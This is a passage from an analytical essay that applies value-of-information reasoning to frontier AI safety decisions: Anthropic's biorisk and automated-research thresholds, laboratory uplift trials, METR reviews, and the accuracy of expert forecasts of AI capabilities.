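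A failure to rule out ASL-4 would also have been much more disruptive. The policy had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, so Anthropic would probably have had to hold the model back until it had worked them out. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticizes this lack of preparation. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define detailed "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but the later policy contained only the broad capability thresholds. The company replied that it has a defined process for changing its commitments. Whoever is right, vague warning signs make a test less valuable because nobody has settled in advance which results would change the decision.

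Expert probing was still a reasonable choice for ASL-4 because one convincing demonstration of new weapons design might have justified withholding the model, which a small rise in a question-set score could hardly have done. The earlier example of daily probing is similar.

### How low a threshold "cannot rule out" implies

Anthropic has not said at what probability it considers a risk ruled out. If this decision threshold is 5 percent, then by the formula in the doctor's example, the safeguard does 19 times as much good on a model that has crossed the capability threshold as harm on one that has not. At 1 percent, the ratio is 99. Such ratios are plausible for weapons that could start a pandemic. Kaplan told Perrigo that most other dangerous acts by terrorists might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

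Under the rule, the safeguard also goes on at a lower measured ability, and at a still lower one when the developer is less certain. In the earlier example, where the capability threshold is 50 points, the chance that the model has crossed it reaches 5 percent at an estimate of about 45 if the prior is 3 points wide, and at about 40 if the prior is 6 points wide. The company warned in a footnote to the policy of a possibly substantial period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk.

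Better tests can therefore delay the need for a safeguard, because they reduce uncertainty and let the developer clear models that would otherwise remain in doubt. But clearing a model requires strong evidence. If the initial probability that the model is above the capability threshold is 50 percent, a test result can bring it below 5 percent only if that result is more than 19 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. If the initial probability is 20 percent, the result needs to be only about 5 times as likely. The planning trial could not have provided the 19-to-1 evidence by itself, given its small groups and the change in grading.

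The two releases give some evidence of where Anthropic's decision threshold lay. If the safeguard had about the same benefits and drawbacks for both models, Anthropic must have put the probability that the model had crossed the capability threshold below its decision threshold for Sonnet 4 and above it for Opus 4. The decision threshold was therefore low but not close to zero, since few people could have been certain that Sonnet 4 was below the capability threshold after its middling virology scores. Although Opus 4 was closer to the capability threshold, the probability for Sonnet 4 may well have been closer to the decision threshold, in which case its tests were worth more.

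### Do the tests measure the danger?

It is harder to tell whether any of these scores show what a novice could do in a laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

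One of their complaints is about standard question sets. A model that does badly on them probably adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real task. Models had already reached expert level on most of the public sets. Such tests have high sensitivity and low specificity. They were useful while weaker models still failed them, since a failure could justify leaving a safeguard off. Once every new model passes, the test no longer distinguishes between models and cannot change the decision.

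Ho and Berg also found the planning trial hard to interpret. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or explain where its uplift benchmarks came from. The benchmark for significant additional risk was five times the internet-only average, which was 25 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift. The trial could therefore have cleared a model or left it in doubt, but it could not have reached that benchmark. This flaw had little effect on the ASL-3 decision, because doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguard. It would matter much more to a government that wanted proof of danger before imposing safeguards.

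Skeptics are most concerned that a written plan does not test whether its author can handle cells and equipment, a skill people learn mostly by practice, or get access to a laboratory without being noticed. Ho and Berg think skeptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, but they agree that answering the objection would probably require trials in real laboratories.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the best reply. It concedes that written trials are imperfect, but argues that they show real assistance is plausible because they compare the model with the internet, the most accessible alternative for a would-be attacker. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone, which suggests that the models had changed, not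 just the testers' worries. Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which some of the eight participants had Claude and the rest had only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. If novices can follow laboratory instructions without help, hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than skeptics believe.

The pilot had eight people and fairly basic procedures, so it only weakly supports that conclusion. The argument about plausibility is stronger, at least for Opus 4. Under a low decision threshold, Anthropic only had to show that it could not confidently rule out novices building a weapon, not that they could build one. Ho and Berg reached the same view and called the decision to activate ASL-3 largely justified.

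Their criticism applies more strongly to the release of Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, which relied on the tests to show safety. Written tests leave out laboratory work, which probably makes them exaggerate the danger, so a result that indicates safety is more trustworthy than one that indicates danger. Other shortcuts make the tests understate the danger. A real attacker could spend months on the task and might be more determined than a participant with two days. Ho and Berg also note that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities or test for them too little, because finding them brings extra safeguards. Anthropic went against that incentive in its decision on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4.

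### Testing after the safeguard was on

Once Opus 4 was running under ASL-3, another capability test could affect that safeguard only if it made Anthropic confident enough to remove it or scale it back. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 30 percent chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold. The safeguard costs 1 unit a month and prevents an expected loss of 20 units a month if the model has crossed. The decision threshold is therefore 5 percent, and a test would have to lower the probability from 30 percent to below 5 percent to justify removing the safeguard.

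A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity would be worth nothing, because even a clear result would lower the probability only to about 10 percent, and Anthropic would keep the safeguard on. If the sensitivity were 95 percent instead, a clear result would lower the probability to 2.6 percent, and Anthropic could remove the safeguard. This test would be worth 0.275 units for each month the model remained in use.

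Anthropic had also already paid to build the classifiers and strengthen its security, so removing the protections would save only their running costs. If those were half a unit a month, the decision threshold would fall to 2.5 percent, and even the better test could no longer justify removal. Evidence that would not have justified building a safeguard can therefore be enough to justify keeping it.

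The value of a better test also fell over time. Anthropic retired Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, about 13 months after its release, according to its *Model deprecations*. In the example, with running costs at one unit, the better test would be worth about 2.8 units if its results arrived after three months, but only 1.1 if they arrived after nine. Many users would have moved to newer models well before the retirement. Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes its ASL-3 safeguard as still precautionary. The policy did not require new tests for such a small upgrade, but Anthropic ran some automated ones anyway. These included tests meant to rule out ASL-4, where a worrying result could have led to stronger protections.

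A test that informs decisions about several models can be worth much more than one that informs a single decision. Clearing Opus 4 would have provided little evidence about its stronger successors, but a good measurement of how much a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back would apply to all of them. In September 2025, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory trial to measure this, and the results were not yet available.

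Research on the safeguard itself can also be a better use of effort than another capability test. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that redirected almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that retrained classifiers had cut these redirects by about 85 percent in its tests, while still generally blocking harmful and professional research requests.

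Such an improvement saves money and reduces inconvenience whether or not the model is dangerous. The better capability test in the example was worth 0.275 units a month. A refinement that cut the safeguard's running cost by more than 27.5 percent without weakening its protection would be worth more than that, and one that cut it by more than 70 percent would be worth more than even a perfect capability test. But the classifiers on Opus 4 were narrow from the start, so they probably had less unnecessary blocking to remove than those on Fable 5.

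## Anthropic's thresholds for biology and automated research, 2025 to 2026

The tests of Claude Opus 4 left Anthropic unsure whether the model had crossed the capability threshold for biological weapons, so the company added the safeguard. Nine months later, in February 2026, it had stronger models and more results but was no more certain. When it announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that month, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because they cover little of what an attacker would have to do.

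Suppose a dangerous model passes such a test 99 percent of the time and a harmless one 90 percent of the time, since both have learned the textbook material. If a developer puts the chance of danger at 30 percent, a pass raises that estimate only to 32 percent. A failure would lower it to 4 percent, but the developer should expect one only 7 percent of the time.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

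To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

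About 5.2 percent of the group with language models (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group (five people). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

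So few people finished the sequence that the trial was unlikely to detect even a large effect on completion. If models had doubled the success rate to 13 percent, the expected gap between the groups would have been only 1.4 standard errors. The pooled estimate is more informative, but its interval runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists over a summer, but it is weak evidence about the question that matters for catastrophic risk, which is whether the models made rare successes somewhat more common.

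### When the answer arrives after the next model

By the time these results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer can still learn about a new model from a result about an old one, but mostly when the result is worrying. If the mid-2025 models had helped novices a great deal, their stronger successors would presumably have helped at least as much. The older models helped only a little, which leaves open how much the newer ones help. Anthropic already had its safeguard in place, so only a reassuring result about the newer models could have changed what it did, and these results didn't provide that reassurance.

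The earlier bell-curve example shows how much the delay could cost a developer. In that example, the safeguard breaks even at a score of 50, the prior has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a wrong choice loses 1 million dollars for each point between the true score and 50. If the prior mean is 50, a perfect test is worth about 1.2 million dollars, but only if the result arrives before the decision.

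Suppose instead that the result arrives when a successor is about to replace the model, and that the developer expects the successor to score 6 points higher, give or take 3. The developer will add the safeguard unless the result shows that the old model is more than 6 points weaker than expected. This late result is worth about $25,000. If two generations pass and the expected gain is 12 points, the result is worth about $20. A perfect test of the first successor, finished in time, would be worth $151,000, because it would also measure the uncertain improvement between the two models.

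A prompt but poor test can therefore be worth more than an excellent one that arrives late. With the prior mean at 50, a prompt test of the original model with an error of 30 points, ten times the prior width, would be worth about $119,000, nearly five times the value of the perfect result that arrives one generation late.

This calculation counts only the trial's value for the decision about one model's safeguard. The trial also measured how much performance on written questions overstates help in the laboratory, which can help developers interpret quick tests of later models. That measurement loses value more slowly than the result for one model, although the overstatement may shrink as models get better at guiding people through practical work.

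### Four versions of the research threshold

Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity with its capability threshold for automating research. That threshold exists mainly because AI that speeds up its own development could bring on every other danger faster than developers can prepare for it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

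Two weeks later it replaced that threshold, and it revised the new one twice within five months.

| Date | Where the threshold lay |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | At a lower level, a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. At a higher level, it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. |
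| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities and not to the productivity of researchers. |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that plausibly owes much to automation. |

The April clarification matters because it can change whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or a gain of 81 times. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, and this doubles only the progress in algorithms, efficiency improves 9 times while computing power still grows 3 times. The combined gain is then 27 times,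 or one and a half years of ordinary progress. On one reading of the February wording, the model has crossed the threshold, but on the other it is only halfway from the ordinary pace to a doubling.

In July, Anthropic decided that AI tools doubling the pace of research would not meet its automated research threshold if progress would otherwise have halved because easy improvements had run out. The overall pace would then stay the same, which gives no strong reason to expect further acceleration. The threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

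In both rulings, Anthropic chose the reading of the threshold that a developer would meet later. Its reasons are sensible, but a company that interprets its own threshold while its models approach it will always be suspected of moving the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met even the narrower version.

### How a factor of 1.97 became "not yet"

The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample and coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and objected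 that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it.

Acceleration of that kind was the main question by August, when Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI in the public version, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

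In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. If losses grow gradually with distance from the threshold, paces of 1.97 and 2.03 call for nearly the same precautions, and mistaking one for the other causes almost no loss. The public wording was misleading because it gave only the side of the threshold on which the estimate fell.

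The review accompanied a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, working the combined hours of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, they estimated that its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had been about 1.7 before newer, unreleased models raised it.

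If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that interval implies about a 37 percent chance that the true factor exceeds 2. The estimate is only a third of a standard deviation from that threshold. By the earlier formula, another measurement would have about 65 percent of the value it would have if the estimate were exactly at the threshold, provided the result could change an action.

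More data of the same kind would settle only part of the question. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices of analysis, a wider range than the statistical interval. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

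The baseline is also open to interpretation. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy instead requires a pace double both the fastest the company has sustained without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the rest would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace, which is 1.9 times the old one, would then be only 1.6 times the pace without AI.

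### Met on expectations

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company reached this judgment from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and not from the observed abilities of existing ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The statements are compatible because the documentation covers a single model, while the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

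Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Capable people with much of the same evidence therefore disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold, and part of their disagreement was about what the threshold meant.

Acting on forecasts is a reasonable answer to the problem of late results, because the developer does not have to wait for confirmation. Faster research shows up in a benchmark trend only after it has produced better models, just as the laboratory trial showed what models could do only after they had successors. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward.

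But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, and the redactions covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not explain which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, or what would lead it to reverse this one.

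### What a vague line does to the value of a test

These disputes involve different kinds of vagueness, which affect the value of a test differently. The bell-curve example illustrates this. The prior over the model's true score $x$ again has mean $m$ and width $s = 3$, but the developer no longer knows the score $T$ at which the safeguard becomes worth its cost. The developer's belief about $T$ is a bell curve with mean 50 and width $\sigma$, independent of the prior over $x$.

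Sometimes nobody will know where the threshold is even when the decision is due. This is roughly the situation in biology, where researchers do not know how much help a novice would need before attacks became appreciably more likely. If the model's capability is $x$ and the threshold is $T$, adding the safeguard gains $k(x-T)$, which averages $k(x-50)$ over the possible thresholds. The developer should therefore act as if the threshold were 50. Not knowing the threshold makes the decision worse on average, but learning the model's capability is worth exactly as much as if the threshold were known to be 50.

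The result is different if the developer must choose its tests now but will learn where the threshold is before choosing the safeguard. Something like this happened with the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic set it at models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, it moved the threshold to models that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with possible harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less potential harm but more expert help from the model, so a test designed for the old threshold might show little about whether a model meets the new one.

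In this case the developer should value a perfect test by what it adds to knowledge of the line. With $D = |m-50|$, that is

$$k\left[\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}\;L\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right) - \sigma\,L\!\left(\frac{D}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the value of learning both the capability and the line, and the second is the value of learning the line alone. If the line is as uncertain as the capability, $\sigma$ equals $s$. When $D$ is zero, the value in units of $ks$ is then 0.56 minus 0.40, or 0.17 when calculated from unrounded terms, compared with 0.40 for a known line. When $D$ is two prior widths, the value is 0.050 minus 0.0085, or about 0.042, compared with 0.0085 for a known line.

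The peak becomes lower and broader because the threshold will probably not stay where the developer expects it. If the prior mean is 50, the threshold will typically settle 2 or 3 points to one side, which makes the choice easier and the test less necessary. If the prior mean is 44, the threshold may settle close to it, which would make the test more useful. The two curves cross when the prior mean is about 0.7 prior widths from the expected threshold. Beyond that distance, a test is more valuable if the developer will settle the threshold later than if it is already fixed.

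The remaining possibility is that the developer strengthens its protection gradually as the estimate rises, so no single score triggers action. As the insurance example showed, the value of information then has a plateau instead of a peak. The table uses the adjustable safeguard from the same section, with thresholds spread from 40 to 60 points.

| Prior mean | Line known, or unknown throughout | Line settled after the tests are chosen | Protection added by degrees |
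|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,197,000 dollars | 496,000 dollars | 225,000 dollars |
| 47 | 250,000 dollars | 349,000 dollars | 225,000 dollars |
| 44 | 25,000 dollars | 125,000 dollars | 217,000 dollars |

A developer that expects to redraw its thresholds should therefore spread its testing more widely than the simple rule suggests. A developer that will never know exactly where the threshold is, but must still make an on-or-off choice, should keep concentrating its testing on models near its best guess of the threshold.

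### Clarifying the line or testing again

A developer could put the same effort into locating the threshold instead of running another test. In this decision model, uncertainty about the threshold and uncertainty about the AI's capability are interchangeable. If they are equally large, locating the threshold is worth as much as measuring the capability perfectly, which is 1.2 million dollars when the prior mean is 50.

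Whether the developer should do both projects depends on the distance. At 50, they are partly substitutes, because once one is done the other adds only 496,000 dollars. At 44, each is worth 25,000 dollars alone, but together they are worth 151,000. A developer who judged them separately might reject both, even though the pair would be worthwhile.

After several rounds of testing, the developer usually knows the model's capability more precisely than it knows where the threshold is. Suppose the capability estimate is 49 with a width of 1 point, and the threshold is still uncertain by 3 points. Another perfect test would be worth $83,000, while finding the threshold would be worth $763,000, and the result would apply to later models too. The situation was probably similar for the research threshold in the fall of 2026, when the choice of analysis changed the estimated acceleration more than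 statistical error did.

These figures assume that the developer discovers the point at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile. If Anthropic had set the line at a factor of exactly 2.00 on one particular index, observers could have agreed more easily on whether it had been crossed, but they would have known no more about when extra security becomes worthwhile. A precise line in the wrong place can even make decisions worse. The April clarification was more useful because it addressed which kind of doubling would be likely to lead to further increases. A study of how much extra progress comes from more productive researchers would also help.

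Even an arbitrary line prevents a company from picking the most convenient reading after it sees the result, as long as the company fixed the index, baseline and margin of error in advance. The calculation omits this benefit, which matters most to outsiders because they have to rely on the company's interpretation.

### Which actions a crossing still changes

All of these values depend on the developer acting on the result. The February 2026 policy weakened the link between results and action by dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause if its protections were inadequate. It also dropped the commitment, part of the old research threshold, to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals.

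Crossing the biology threshold now changes little, because Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections whatever other developers do. That is reassuring, but it means that Anthropic almost certainly won't remove the safeguard because of a result like the laboratory trial's. Crossing the automated research threshold has more varied consequences.

| Possible action | What a crossing changes |
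|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Little, since Anthropic had launched its projects by April 2026 |
| Logging and monitoring all critical AI development | Anthropic plans to complete it at this threshold |
| Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report | Review becomes compulsory, though METR had already reviewed parts of two reports |
| Protection against theft by governments | No firm commitment, only a recommendation to the whole industry |
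| Delaying development or release | Compulsory only in particular competitive situations |

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument and that Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In other situations it would "strongly consider pausing", but it has not promised to pause.

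In 2025, doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold was enough for Anthropic to activate a safeguard. The new rules require a delay only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong, so Anthropic can continue when it is unsure about them.

It also lowers the value of capability tests for the decision to delay. Suppose that crossing the threshold would lead to a delay in only one of ten competitive situations, that the developer will know which situation it is in, and that the situation is unrelated to the model's score. A test that was worth $1.2 million is then worth about $120,000 for that decision. Finding out what competitors have built and how well they protect it might be a better use of the effort.

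Anthropic's main reason for the change is that pausing alone might leave the world less safe, partly because the company would lose its ability to do safety research. In their assessment, the GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund largely accept this reasoning, but they fear that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, probably more than publishing a frank report and releasing the model anyway. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

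GovAI proposes some ways to restore part of the link between evidence and action. Anthropic could require its board to approve any release above a certain level of capability, or commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals. With either measure, crossing a threshold would have a definite consequence, but Anthropic would not have to stop unilaterally.

Another of Anthropic's reasons is the incentive that Ho and Berg noted. A company that faces costly measures or a pause after crossing a threshold has reason not to declare the crossing. The expected-value formula assumes that the decision-maker interprets the result honestly, so a test under a strict rule can be worth less than the formula implies. A company under a weaker rule may report results more candidly, but those results may change fewer actions.

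The November determination fits that argument. Anthropic declared that it had met a vaguely worded threshold before it judged that any released model had done so. That would have been much harder if the declaration had required it to stop. However, Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing, where understating a known risk could have had legal consequences, so the softer policy may not explain its candor.

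Soon afterward, the company paused general releases, as Eadicicco reported on November 30, a costly step that the threshold did not require. If the company's conclusion about the research threshold contributed to that decision, a crossing still changed an important action, but through its leaders' judgment. To calculate the value of the next test, an outsider would need to know how those leaders weigh evidence, which the written policy does not specify.

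## Expert forecasts of AI performance in virology

Every value calculated so far for a capability test depends on a prior, which somebody has to supply. For biological weapons, the obvious people to ask are biologists, security specialists and forecasters with good records. Some of them predicted how AI models would perform, and later tests showed that their predictions were often far off. The bell-curve example can show how such errors affect a testing plan.

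### A match expected after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Each participant estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated that chance under thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some ability, and under others in which companies and governments had added protections.

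One scenario in the survey was an AI model matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

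The forecast mattered because the experts' risk estimates depended heavily on this event. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, but 1.5 percent if a model matched the virologists by early 2026. Together, these figures limit how likely the experts can have thought a match was. If its probability was $q$ and the risk without it was $r$, then

$$0.3 = 1.5\,q + r\,(1-q).$$

Since $r$ cannot be negative, $q$ was at most 20 percent. Group medians need not obey this equation exactly, so the limit is rough.

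Suppose a government would require extra safeguards if it thought the annual risk was above 0.5 percent. The virology comparison could change that decision, and its value is proportional to $q$. An official who put $q$ at 1 percent would value the comparison a twentieth as much as one who put it at 20 percent, and might well have postponed it for years. The researchers instead made the comparison at once. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they did so because the experts thought a match would raise the risk so much.

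The experts also thought protections would reduce the risk. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and guarded against jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and if the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A laboratory result that most people overestimated

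Forecasters in a later survey erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before they came out. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and that 27 percent of those who also had AI models would. Both figures were too high, the second by a factor of about five.

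| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the laboratory work best. There were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups could be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who asks only specialists for a prior may not get the best one.

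The trial's results may explain why people overestimated the models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

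After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which would not have changed a decision with a threshold of 0.5 percent. A different result might have changed it, since the forecasters' median rose to 0.7 percent when they imagined a new trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

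The 0.3 percent estimate is surprisingly low. This group gave it after o3 had matched the virologists, a result that the earlier experts had said would mean a risk of 1.5 percent. The later survey also defined an outbreak more broadly, which should have produced a higher estimate. Judging by the group sizes, most of the respondents were different people, and they may have put less weight on written tests. But a planner who had relied on the earlier conditional estimate would have expected a much larger change in opinion.

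The forecasters' estimates were also closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that this was because the forecasters had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Agreement that comes from seeing other people's forecasts can be misleading. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of respondents predicted that between 6 and 7.5 percent of the AI group would succeed. In a group of 77, only five successes would fall in that range. Even if the true success rate were 7 percent, the number of successes would differ from five by chance about four times in five. The range describes how much the forecasters agreed, and a developer who used it as the width of a prior would be far too confident.

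### Other forecasts of AI progress

Researchers have also collected forecasts of AI performance outside virology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed predictions by 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's forecasts for a hard programming test, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its forecasts for the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 percent success.

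| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
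| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts of test scores have more often been too low than too high. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress since 2022, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports the same bias in benchmark forecasts on a public forecasting site. Some of the evidence is noisy. For example, a reader of the programming forecast pointed out that the 33 percent score came from solving five of only 15 problems.

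Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been both too high and too low. People underestimated revenue from AI, and overestimated public concern and how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "High" during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but a single case is weak evidence of that, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten.

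Sometimes the forecasters were right, and their forecasts were a good reason not to wait for a test. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, experts and superforecasters said their views on whether AI would triple the pace of progress would hardly change if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Many already expected AI to do so by 2027. Success on month-long projects would have changed their views more. AI passed the human baseline on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, scoring 1.13 against a median forecast of 1.1 in Epoch AI's review.

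### Wrong centre and wrong width

A single surprise does not show whether a prior was centred in the wrong place or was too narrow. Suppose that in early 2025 two forecasters both saw a 50 percent chance that a model would match the virologists before 2032. One put the chance of a match in 2025 at 10 percent, and the other put it at 0.1 percent. The match came in 2025, so both priors were centred too late, but only the second forecaster had nearly ruled it out.

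The two errors have different effects in the bell-curve example, where the threshold is 50 points and the loss is $1 million per point. A developer whose prior has a mean of 47 and a width of 3 leaves the safeguard off and values a perfect test at $250,000. If the mean should have been 53, leaving the safeguard off loses $3.25 million on average, all of which a perfect test would prevent. A wrong mean can therefore make the developer both take the wrong action and undervalue the test that would correct it.

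In this example, the choice depends only on the mean, so a wrong width doesn't change the action. It mainly affects the value of testing, by an amount that depends on the distance to the threshold. The table assumes that the developer believes the width is 1.5 points when it should be 3.

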